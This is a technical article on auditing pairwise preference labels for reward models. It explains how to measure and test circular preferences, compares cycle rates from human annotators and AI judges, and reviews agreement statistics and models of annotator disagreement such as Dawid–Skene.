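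For five responses, each circular triad adds 16 percentage points to the cyclic share, so the two triads in the example raise it from 20% to 52%. That increase is 32 of a possible 80 points, or 40%, which equals 1 minus the coefficient of 0.6. When the number of responses is odd and each pair has one win or loss, the cyclic share therefore adds no information to the triad count. For these data, HodgeRank is useful mainly for its residuals, which show where the inconsistency lies.

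Residuals are more informative when the data record strength of preference or pool several annotators' votes. If an annotator rates A slightly better than B (1), B slightly better than C (1), and A clearly better than C (2), the two smaller gaps add up to the larger one and the residuals are zero. For pooled votes, Jiang and colleagues suggest several codings, including the logarithm of the odds. The Bradley–Terry model uses this scale, so votes that follow the model exactly leave no residual. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes, all three gaps are 0.69 and remain entirely as residuals. Unanimous votes have infinite odds, so the auditor needs to add a small amount, such as half a vote, to both sides.

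When some comparisons are missing, HodgeRank can also split the cyclic part into a portion from inconsistent triples and a portion from longer loops that the triples don't explain. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, diners may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them may prefer the second group to the first. Inconsistency confined to triples of similar items leaves the broad ranking intact, but a large contribution from longer loops casts doubt on the whole ranking.

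Jiang and colleagues called the residual a "certificate of reliability", but they gave no formal test of how large it must be to matter. Singh and Davidov have since developed such tests, which are needed because random mistakes also create cycles. Telling the two apart is becoming more important in practice because some reward models can now learn cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, proposes a model with one component for the ranking and another for cyclic preferences. If the cycles in the training data are mostly mistakes, the second component could learn those mistakes.

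### Transitivity as a cheap test of self-consistency

The usual way to measure an annotator's consistency is to ask the same questions again later, which costs extra labels and may catch the annotator when tired. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed using cycles instead. If an annotator has already compared responses in sets of three, the auditor can calculate the share of consistent triples without asking anything twice. The proposal then corrects for chance:

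score = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

When ties are allowed, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers to a triple are consistent, so Amidei uses a chance share of 0.48. With forced choices, 6 of the 8 possible sets are consistent, so the chance share is 0.75. The annotator in the example answered 8 of 10 triples consistently, which gives a score of only (0.8 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.2. The same answers would score 0.61 if ties had been allowed and the annotator had never used them.

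The correction's chance share of 0.48 is based on an annotator who answers at random and calls a tie a third of the time. Someone who never uses ties and picks randomly between the two responses will be consistent on about 75% of triples, and will score 0.52 instead of 0. An auditor should base the chance share on how often each annotator uses ties.

Amidei thought the measure was unsuitable for forced choices because the chance share is so high, and suggested that this might explain why Hui and Berberich found forced choices so much more consistent. It explains only part of the difference, because after correcting for chance, their 96% for forced choices becomes 0.84 and their 75% with ties becomes 0.52.

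Amidei's paper sets out the theory without testing it on annotators, and later work on AI judges suggests that checking for cycles can't replace repeating questions. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed the least from one run to the next. Similarly, an annotator could rank responses by a passing mood without producing cycles, then rank them differently the next day, while another could give the same circular answers every time. Checking for cycles is still an easy way to find people and prompts that need a closer look, especially if the comparisons already exist.

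## Telling chance cycles from real ones

Labels can contain cycles even when no annotator's preferences do. Random clicking makes 25% of triads circular, and an annotator with a real ranking also produces cycles when some of the choices are close. An auditor needs to know what cycle rate noise would produce before interpreting the observed rate.

### How often noise makes a cycle

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Each preference has odds of 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies odds along a chain, so A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. One label per pair can then form a cycle in two directions:

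- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.11
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.11

Together they make 22% of triads circular, even though the underlying preferences form a perfect ranking. The rate falls quickly as the gap between responses grows.

| Preference between neighbours | Preference for A over C | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
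| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

An auditor should therefore expect a cycle rate of 20% from a dataset full of near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are also equally likely in every row of the table, which will be useful below.

The chance rate also depends on who supplied the labels. If three annotators each follow a randomly chosen ranking and judge every pair, their majority votes form a cycle 5.6% of the time (1 in 18). The rate rises to 25% if three different people label each pair by flipping coins.

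### Stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity is a condition on choice probabilities instead of single choices. Suppose people prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. The condition has three common forms:

- Weak: they prefer A to C at least half the time.
- Moderate: they prefer A to C at least as often as the weaker of the other two preferences.
- Strong: they prefer A to C at least as often as the stronger of the other two.

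Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least 50% prefer A to C, the moderate form requires at least 60%, and the strong form at least 70%. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three but is stricter, because it predicts a specific share, about 78%. Only a failure of the weak form means that the majority preferences form a cycle.

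These conditions also limit the expected rate of cycles when each pair has one independent label. Under moderate or strong transitivity, the rate can't exceed 25%. Under weak transitivity it can reach 50%, for example if A always beats B, B always beats C, and people split evenly between A and C.

An auditor needs repeated labels for each pair to test the conditions directly, because a single label can't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% one. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, the auditor needs about 31 labels before the 95% margin of error excludes an even split. A triad has three pairs to test, and MultiPref has four labels per pair.

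Even hundreds of labels may be too few to settle a close case. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. With "no preference" answers left out, the majorities for all 15 pairs fit one ranking, so there are no cycles. But 51.8% preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona, 55.9% preferred Barcelona to Milan, and only 50.9% preferred St. Gallen to Milan. Those shares satisfy weak transitivity but not the moderate or strong forms. Each share has a margin of error of about six points, so chance could easily explain the failures. Confirming that 50.9% is lower than 51.8% would take more than 20,000 answers per pair.

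### Real cycles from pooled annotators

The previous section's Condorcet example had three annotators with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If a third of a large population holds each ranking, each step in the resulting cycle has a two-thirds majority, so the cycle is a real feature of the population's preferences.

If two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, then labeling each pair with one randomly chosen annotator produces a circular triad with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 33%. Coin flips would produce one 25% of the time, so one label per pair barely distinguishes a population with a strong cycle from one with no preferences. More annotators per pair make the difference clear.

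| Source of the labels | One annotator per pair | Majority of nine new annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups with rotated rankings | 33% | 63% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% |
| A Bradley–Terry ranking with 60% preferences between neighbours | 22% | 12% |

An auditor could reliably distinguish a cycle rate of 33% from one of 25% with about 220 prompts, but only if the population were cyclic on every prompt. Real datasets are mixed. If half the prompts have rotated groups and the other half have a clear ranking with 90% preferences between neighbours, single labels give a cycle rate of 17.7%. A dataset with no real cycles, in which two-thirds of people prefer each response to the next one down, gives almost the same rate, 17.8%.

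Annotator identities help more than extra prompts, because the rotated population produces no cycles when the same person judges all three pairs.

Pooling answers from consistent annotators can produce a loop, but the shares around a three-step loop can't average more than two-thirds, because each consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the steps. If 80% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the average is 75%, so some annotators must have given circular answers, unless small samples inflated the shares or different people judged different pairs.

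In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with three or more annotators, at least one majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each annotator draws a ranking at random, with better responses more likely to come first. Across a large population, the share preferring one response to another would match the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair. These probabilities can't form a cycle, so the majority cycles come from the panel being small. The theorem gives good reason to expect some majority cycles among many responses, but it doesn't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences or that many triads are circular.

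### Real cycles within one person

One person can produce a stable cycle by switching criteria. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of gambles. Across five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. People could read the prize as a number but had to judge the chance from the shaded part of a disc. Several took the bigger prize when the chances looked about the same, and the better chance when the difference was obvious. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next in the series, but preferred the last to the first.

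An annotator could treat AI responses the same way. Suppose A is the easiest to read and the least accurate, C is the hardest to read and the most accurate, and B is in between. An annotator who cares most about accuracy but doesn't notice small differences in it will pick A over B and B over C for readability, then C over A for accuracy. Unlike a cycle caused by random noise, this one should return when the annotator judges the same pairs again.

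Researchers disagree about how often people really have circular preferences. Tversky chose eight people out of 18 because a trial session suggested that they would choose in cycles, so his experiment shows that such cycles can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They pointed out that a person whose ranking changes from moment to moment can break weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a circular preference, just as the rotated population does. When they allowed for this, they found many of the studies compatible with transitive preferences. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) list several newer studies that report intransitive choices and describe the debate about their prevalence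 as open.

### Tests for cyclic preferences

The oldest test, from Kendall and Babington Smith, compares the number of circular triads with the number expected from random choices. Five responses form ten triads, and an annotator choosing at random makes 2.5 of them circular on average, and two or fewer 47% of the time. The annotator in the previous section's example, who had two, could easily have been guessing. Random choices produce no circular triads at all 12% of the time, so an auditor usually has to combine results from several prompts. The test can show that an annotator isn't choosing at random, but it gives little evidence about whether the remaining cycles are real.

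A better comparison is with a transitive model that includes realistic noise:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model, and use it to calculate the probability of each label.
2. Simulate a new set of labels for the same pairs, with the same number of labels per pair.
3. Count the circular triads, and repeat a thousand times.
4. Compare the real count with the simulated ones.

Fitting separate scores to each prompt doesn't work with one label per pair. If the three labels form a ranking, the best-fitting scores are infinitely far apart, so the simulation never produces a cycle there and the real cycles elsewhere look too numerous. Using a reward model's predictions on pairs it wasn't trained on avoids this problem. Suppose there are 300 triads, each from its own prompt, in three groups of 100, and the model predicts that each response beats the one ranked just below it 60% of the time in the first group,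 75% in the second and 90% in the third. The expected number of circular triads is 22 + 11 + 2, or about 35, and chance would usually keep the count between 25 and 46. A count of 50 would suggest something beyond noise. The reward model must be well calibrated, because an overconfident one predicts too few cycles and makes cycles caused by ordinary noise look real.

Singh and Davidov developed a test that uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It gives every item a score, as HodgeRank does, and sums the squared residuals, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The auditor compares this total with the distribution expected when preferences have no cyclic part. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added a cyclic pattern to two overlapping triads. Their test detected the pattern in 82% of runs, while counting circular triads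 detected it in 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate that such tests usually allow. Counting probably did poorly because two triads are hard to detect among 4,060.

The test was designed for measurements such as points margins. Singh and Davidov give a version for win-or-lose labels but say that better tests for such data are still an open problem. With only one comparison per pair, their method also needs outside information about either the amount of noise or which items might be cyclic.

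The test rejected the purely transitive model in all nine NBA seasons examined, with p-values from nearly 0 to 0.045. But the pattern was not very stable. A team involved in cycles one season had a 51% chance of being involved the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Team strength can also change during a season, and Singh and Davidov's 2024 paper notes that changing scores can violate the model without any lasting cyclic structure. Annotators whose standards drift over a long project could have the same effect.

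Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, but given the first two percentages, the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C, so a test with enough labels will reject it. Position bias, where annotators favour the first response, can also cause a rejection. It is the equivalent of home advantage in sport, which Makur and Singh (2024) give as an example of an effect the standard model can't represent. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, they propose a general test of fit and set its threshold by shuffling the data.

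If each pair has labels from two different annotators, the auditor can also run a simple check on the direction of cycles by splitting the labels into two sets, with one label per pair in each, and looking at the triads that are circular in both. The two cycles in such a triad run in the same direction half the time under the Bradley–Terry model and 80% of the time in the population with rotated rankings. Even in that population, only about one triad in nine would be circular in both sets, so the check needs a few hundred prompts. Like Singh and Davidov's test, it detects a cyclic part in the preferences, which may be too weak to reverse any majority.

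### Measured cycle rates

Most recent measurements come from AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three language models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were similar, which is the pattern noise would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the difference in quality, close to what coin flips would produce.

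| Who judged | What they compared | Intransitive triads |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: six Microsoft employees (Carterette and colleagues) | Search results | Under 1% |
| Humans: crowdworkers (Hui and Berberich) | Web pages, without a tie option | 4% |
| Humans: majority votes of 303 students (Cattelan) | Universities | 0 of 20 |
| AI: GPT-4-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | Chat responses | 4–8% |
| AI: GPT-3.5-Turbo (Xu and colleagues) | Chat responses | 21–23% |
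| AI: four judges (Gupta and Kumar) | Coherence of summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| AI: GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 (Jahan and colleagues) | Long answers to questions | 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% |

The tasks in the table differ, and some contain more near-ties than others, so the table doesn't show that people are more consistent than AI judges. None of the human figures come from comparisons of AI responses. There is little evidence on how consistently people judge those, because few public preference datasets can contain a cycle.

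When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, the cycles disappeared and 20 language models fell into a consistent order. Most of the cycles may have been noise, but real cycles that ran in different directions on different prompts would also have disappeared in the average.

### Are most cycles noise?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, treat cycles as noise to remove. When GPT-4o compared ten responses to each problem, 64% of the preference graphs for a coding benchmark and 38% for a mathematics benchmark contained a cycle. These percentages can be high even when few labels are wrong, because each graph has 45 comparisons and one wrong label can be enough to create a cycle.

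Hu and colleagues then had AI judges pick the best of ten answers, with and without first removing the comparisons that caused cycles. Averaged over five benchmarks, removal raised the score by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points for each of four judges, and by 1.2 points for a team of three small ones. (Yu and colleagues also favour filtering, based on an experiment with an AI judge's labels.)

The gains are good evidence that many of these cycles came from mistakes. But several of the benchmarks consist of coding or mathematics problems with right answers, where a correct solution should beat an incorrect one whoever judges. The result doesn't carry over to questions of taste. In the population with rotated rankings, deleting one majority preference from the cycle would also produce a consistent ranking, but it would overrule two-thirds of the people on that pair. Hu and colleagues' theory can't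 show whether such a cycle is a mistake, because it assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that judges randomly reverse parts of it.

Other researchers build preference models that can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which define an arrow on a flat surface. One response beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first, so three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If the second number is the same for every response, the comparison reduces to a difference between scores, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

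The new model predicted 100% of the labels in four small cyclic datasets (216 to 363 examples each), compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. Any single ranking gets at most two of the three labels in a circular triad right, so no Bradley–Terry model could have scored above 67% on complete triads. The results show that the new model can represent cycles, but they aren't evidence that people have cyclic preferences. As described earlier, the researchers built these cycles by switching criteria between GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, so the labels don't record people's choices.

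The paper also gives two UltraFeedback examples meant to show cycles under unchanged criteria. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. The paper explains that some evaluators might prefer A to B or B to C, while others might prefer C to A. At most, that would create a cycle when the evaluators' preferences are pooled, and the paper reports no comparisons by those evaluators. The average ratings it lists rank C first at 4.25, A second at 3.5 and B third at 3.25.

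The model's better results on ordinary data don't settle the question either. It averaged 82.3% on RewardBench, against 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same small size, but with a larger model the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench mostly tests separate pairs with a designated better response, which can't form cycles, so the gains probably come from the model's extra flexibility. Language models trained against it also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than those trained against a Bradley–Terry model, but they wrote longer responses, and by the last round of training they did worse once the benchmark corrected for length.

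*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score to the General Preference Model, so that one response can beat every member of a cycle. Its cyclic test data are also synthetic and built from UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, the combined model beat the best alternative by 1.2 points with a small language model and 0.9 points with a larger one. Some of the paper's other design choices changed the larger model's score by about as much.

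The combined model can't measure how cyclic a dataset is, either. It fully separates the ordinary ranking from the cycles only if the lists of numbers in its cyclic part average zero across responses. In a trained model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. An auditor who finds a large cyclic component in such a model still has to check for cycles in repeated human labels.

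## Measuring and modelling disagreement between annotators

Pooled labels can contain cycles even when each annotator is consistent, because annotators' preferences differ. Auditors can study these differences more directly by having several people label the same pair and comparing their answers. Agreement statistics show how often the answers match. To find out why they don't, an auditor has to read the pairs or fit a model of the annotators. Common models differ in whether they assume each pair has a right answer.

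### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators each label 100 pairs:

| | Annotator 2 picks A | Annotator 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Annotator 1 picks B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 pairs, but two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as Amidei's score for consistent triples:

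kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator picks each response. Both would pick A by chance 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the time and B 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

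alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. The pool here has 105 As and 95 Bs, so two draws differ 50.1% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.501, or 0.50. The two measures are nearly equal in this example, but alpha also works with many annotators and missing labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss's kappa when everyone labels every item, and alpha when different people label different items, as in most preference datasets.

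If annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response, a weighted kappa can penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", opposite extremes are four steps apart, so they count 16 times as much as neighbouring answers. A weighted kappa isn't directly comparable with an unweighted one, such as the 0.46 that Yeh and colleagues found for HH-RLHF.

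The correction for chance can turn high agreement into a low coefficient when one label dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time about whether legal answers were faithful. Most verdicts fell into one category, so chance agreement was 74.7% and kappa was 0.379. With evenly balanced verdicts, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.69. Randomly assigning the responses in each pair to A and B keeps the labels roughly balanced. Reporting raw agreement next to the coefficient lets readers see when imbalance may have lowered it.

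### Seven who like short answers and three who like long ones

A low coefficient doesn't show its cause either. Suppose ten annotators label the same 20 pairs. In ten pairs, only one response is factually correct, and everyone picks it. In the other ten, both responses are correct but one is longer. Seven annotators always pick the shorter response and three always pick the longer one.

Any two annotators agree on all the correctness pairs. On the length pairs, only 24 of the 45 possible pairings of annotators agree, or 53%. Overall agreement is 77%, which gives a kappa of 0.53 if A and B are equally common. Quite different groups of annotators would produce similar figures:

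| Annotators | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Seven like short answers, three like long ones | 77% | 0.53 |
| Ten share the same taste, and each mislabels 13.5% of pairs at random | 77% | 0.53 |
| Seven always agree, three flip coins on every pair | 73% | 0.47 |

Comparing each annotator with the majority seems like an obvious next step, but it can mislead. Each of the three who like long answers matches the majority on ten of the 20 pairs, exactly the score expected from a coin flipper. A rule that dismisses anyone below 60% would probably remove both. Splitting the scores by type of pair separates them:

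| Annotator | Correctness pairs | Length pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Likes long answers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips coins | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

A coin flipper would disagree with the majority on all ten length pairs only about once in 1,000 tries. If the auditor doesn't know which types of pair matter, comparing annotators can help. The three who like long answers agree with one another on all 20 pairs, whereas two coin flippers would agree on about ten. Asking the same people again would also distinguish them from coin flippers. Real annotators are less predictable, so an auditor will usually need more than ten pairs of each type. It is also best to choose the types before looking at the scores, because a search through dozens of types will find one that seems to explain almost any annotator's choices.

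Annotators can agree closely and still produce bad labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project in which researchers classified television programmes by their violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. In preference data, strict instructions can cause the same problem by making annotators apply a rule that users don't share.

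### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data, using the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators compared two responses directly and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. The researchers counted a pair as a "diverging preference" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, so the researchers treated a one-point difference between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

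| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Rates like these depend on the number of annotators. If each annotator independently departs from the usual choice 15% of the time, a panel of three will split on 38% of pairs and a panel of five on 56%. An auditor comparing datasets should therefore draw the same number of labels per pair from each.

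Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example or description | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A detailed answer against a brief one | 38% | 44% |
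| Format | Different uses of lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say that it can't be solved | 4% | 4% |
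| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | False claims or nonsensical text | 14% | 24% |

The causes of disagreement depend on the prompts. Disputes over safety and refusal style were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

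Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influence over 75% of them. The evidence that taste matters more than mistakes is weaker than it looks, because the researchers searched the text for reasons to disagree, and the text can't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a random label. The table has no row for careless labels, and its last row covers errors in the responses, which one annotator may have noticed and another missed, or which they may have weighed differently.

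The categories also involve judgement. The researchers developed them on 100 pairs from each dataset that annotators disagreed on, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. Their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The study is good evidence that reasonable grounds for disagreement are common, but it can't show how many labels annotators would withdraw.

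Reward model scores largely do not reflect these divisions. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions. It was a little smaller when annotators disagreed than when they agreed on a winner, but it did not shrink further when they disagreed more sharply. An AI judge behaved similarly on MultiPref, naming a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of those with an agreed preference.

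### Three ways to model annotators

| Model | Main assumption | Data it needs | How it treats the three who like long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Every pair has one correct label | Several labels per pair, with annotator identities | As unreliable as coin flippers |
| A separate output for each annotator or group | Each has stable preferences | Many labels from each annotator or group | As people who like long answers |
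| A distribution of scores | The prompt and response determine how opinions spread | Several labels per pair, ideally with strength of preference | As 30% of opinions, from unknown people |

### Dawid–Skene and the single correct label

*Users as Annotators* (2025) credits Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper with estimating the correct labels and the annotators' error rates together. The method needs several people to label the same pair, and works as follows:

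1. Guess the correct label for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each annotator's error rates: how often they pick B when A is correct, and A when B is correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each correct label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the first label gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. The other two labels each give odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of B, or 2.25 to 1 together. The combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, so the method overrules the majority with 80% confidence. This is useful when one annotator really does know more than the others.

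The method goes badly wrong on the seven-and-three example. The majority vote marks the short answer as correct in every length pair, so the seven annotators who like short answers appear perfect and the other three appear to be right half the time. Labels from those three then have odds of 1 to 1 and no longer affect the result. Even if the method rated the seven as only 95% accurate, it would turn a preference held by 70% of annotators into odds of 19⁷ to 1, or almost 900 million to one, in favour of the short answer.

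The example breaks two of Dawid–Skene's assumptions. There is no single correct length, and the three annotators' supposed errors aren't independent, because they all occur on the same pairs. Dawid–Skene also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every pair. Near-ties violate this, as they violate the similar assumption in confident learning.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with "tie" as a third possible correct label. They summarise each annotator's reliability as the chance of giving the correct label, averaged across the three label types. On MultiPref the mean was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those who scored under 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so an auditor should check how many labels a low score is based on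 before blaming the annotator.

The HelpSteer2 scores describe positions in the list of labels, not individual annotators. Because the files they used have no annotator identities, Huang and colleagues treated each position as a person, which gave them six "annotators" for a dataset that about 1,000 people had labelled. They found that scoring patterns differed between positions, which may help in training, but each position probably mixes labels from many people.

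Dawid–Skene also raised the share of ties, from 12% under simple aggregation to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped these ties from training and gave less weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. They regard the inferred label as a statistical summary, not as the objectively correct answer. But when people hold strong, opposite preferences about a pair, none of them considers it a tie, and dropping it hides their disagreement.

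The resulting language models generally did better. For Llama 3 trained on MultiPref by direct preference optimization, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues went back to simple aggregation but kept the weighting, so most of it seems to have come from Dawid–Skene. *RE-PO* also reports gains on MultiPref from estimating one reliability number for each of the dataset's 227 annotators (Zhang and colleagues put the number of annotators at 189). Both evaluations relied on AI judges, which tend to pick a clear winner even when people don't agree on one. The gains show that the filtered labels are useful for training models that such judges favour, but they don't show whether the overruled annotators were wrong.

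A related family of methods adds annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each annotator a competence β and multiply the score gap by it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*a* − *b*)))

A competence β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 gives a coin flip, and −1 describes an annotator who tends to pick the worse response. The three annotators who like long answers would need a β near 1 on correctness pairs and near −1 on length pairs. If the score gaps are equally large, the best single value is 0. A model that gives each annotator their own β therefore still assumes a single truth if β only measures how well they follow a shared ranking.

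Shejole and colleagues tested the method on tasks with outside evidence of the right answer. When 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.21% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The difference was larger on a small dataset about reading difficulty, at 69.6% against 68.0%. The method helped most when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers. The ordinary model then deteriorated sharply, while the models that estimate workers' competence deteriorated much less. These results are good reasons to use the method to look for careless or malicious annotators, but the tests didn't include anything like differences in taste.

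### Separate models for people and groups

A model can instead learn each annotator's preferences. Jinadu and Ding put a separate output for each annotator on top of a shared language model. Training averages the prediction errors over only the annotators who labelled an item. In the example, the model would learn to predict that the three annotators who like long answers will choose them. If one of them accidentally clicked on a short answer, that label would then stand out, which it can't in a model of the majority.

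Jinadu and Ding also let the model correct suspicious labels by mixing them with its prediction for the same annotator. In principle, this moves a stray label back towards that annotator's usual judgements, but a high correction setting pushes dissenting labels towards the majority. They tested the approach on hate speech and emotions in online comments, where a single annotator may have supplied thousands of labels.

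Preference datasets rarely have that much data per person. Zhang and colleagues found that MultiPref's annotators averaged about 225 labels each and HelpSteer2's about 75. Users of chat platforms supply even less. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models, with a median of seven conversations each, and 723 PRISM participants with a median of five.

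When an annotator has labelled only a few pairs, it is easy to mistake chance for a real preference. Suppose an annotator labels 20 pairs that differ mainly in length and picks the longer answer 14 times. Someone choosing at random would pick the longer answer at least 14 times with a probability of about 6%, so about 60 of 1,000 such annotators would appear to prefer long answers. An auditor should fit the model on some of each annotator's labels and check whether it predicts that annotator's remaining labels better than a model of the majority does.

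Putting annotators into groups gives each output more data, but assumes that the members of a group want similar things. MultiPref's annotators could naturally be grouped into experts and ordinary crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so experts can hardly be treated as sharing one point of view.

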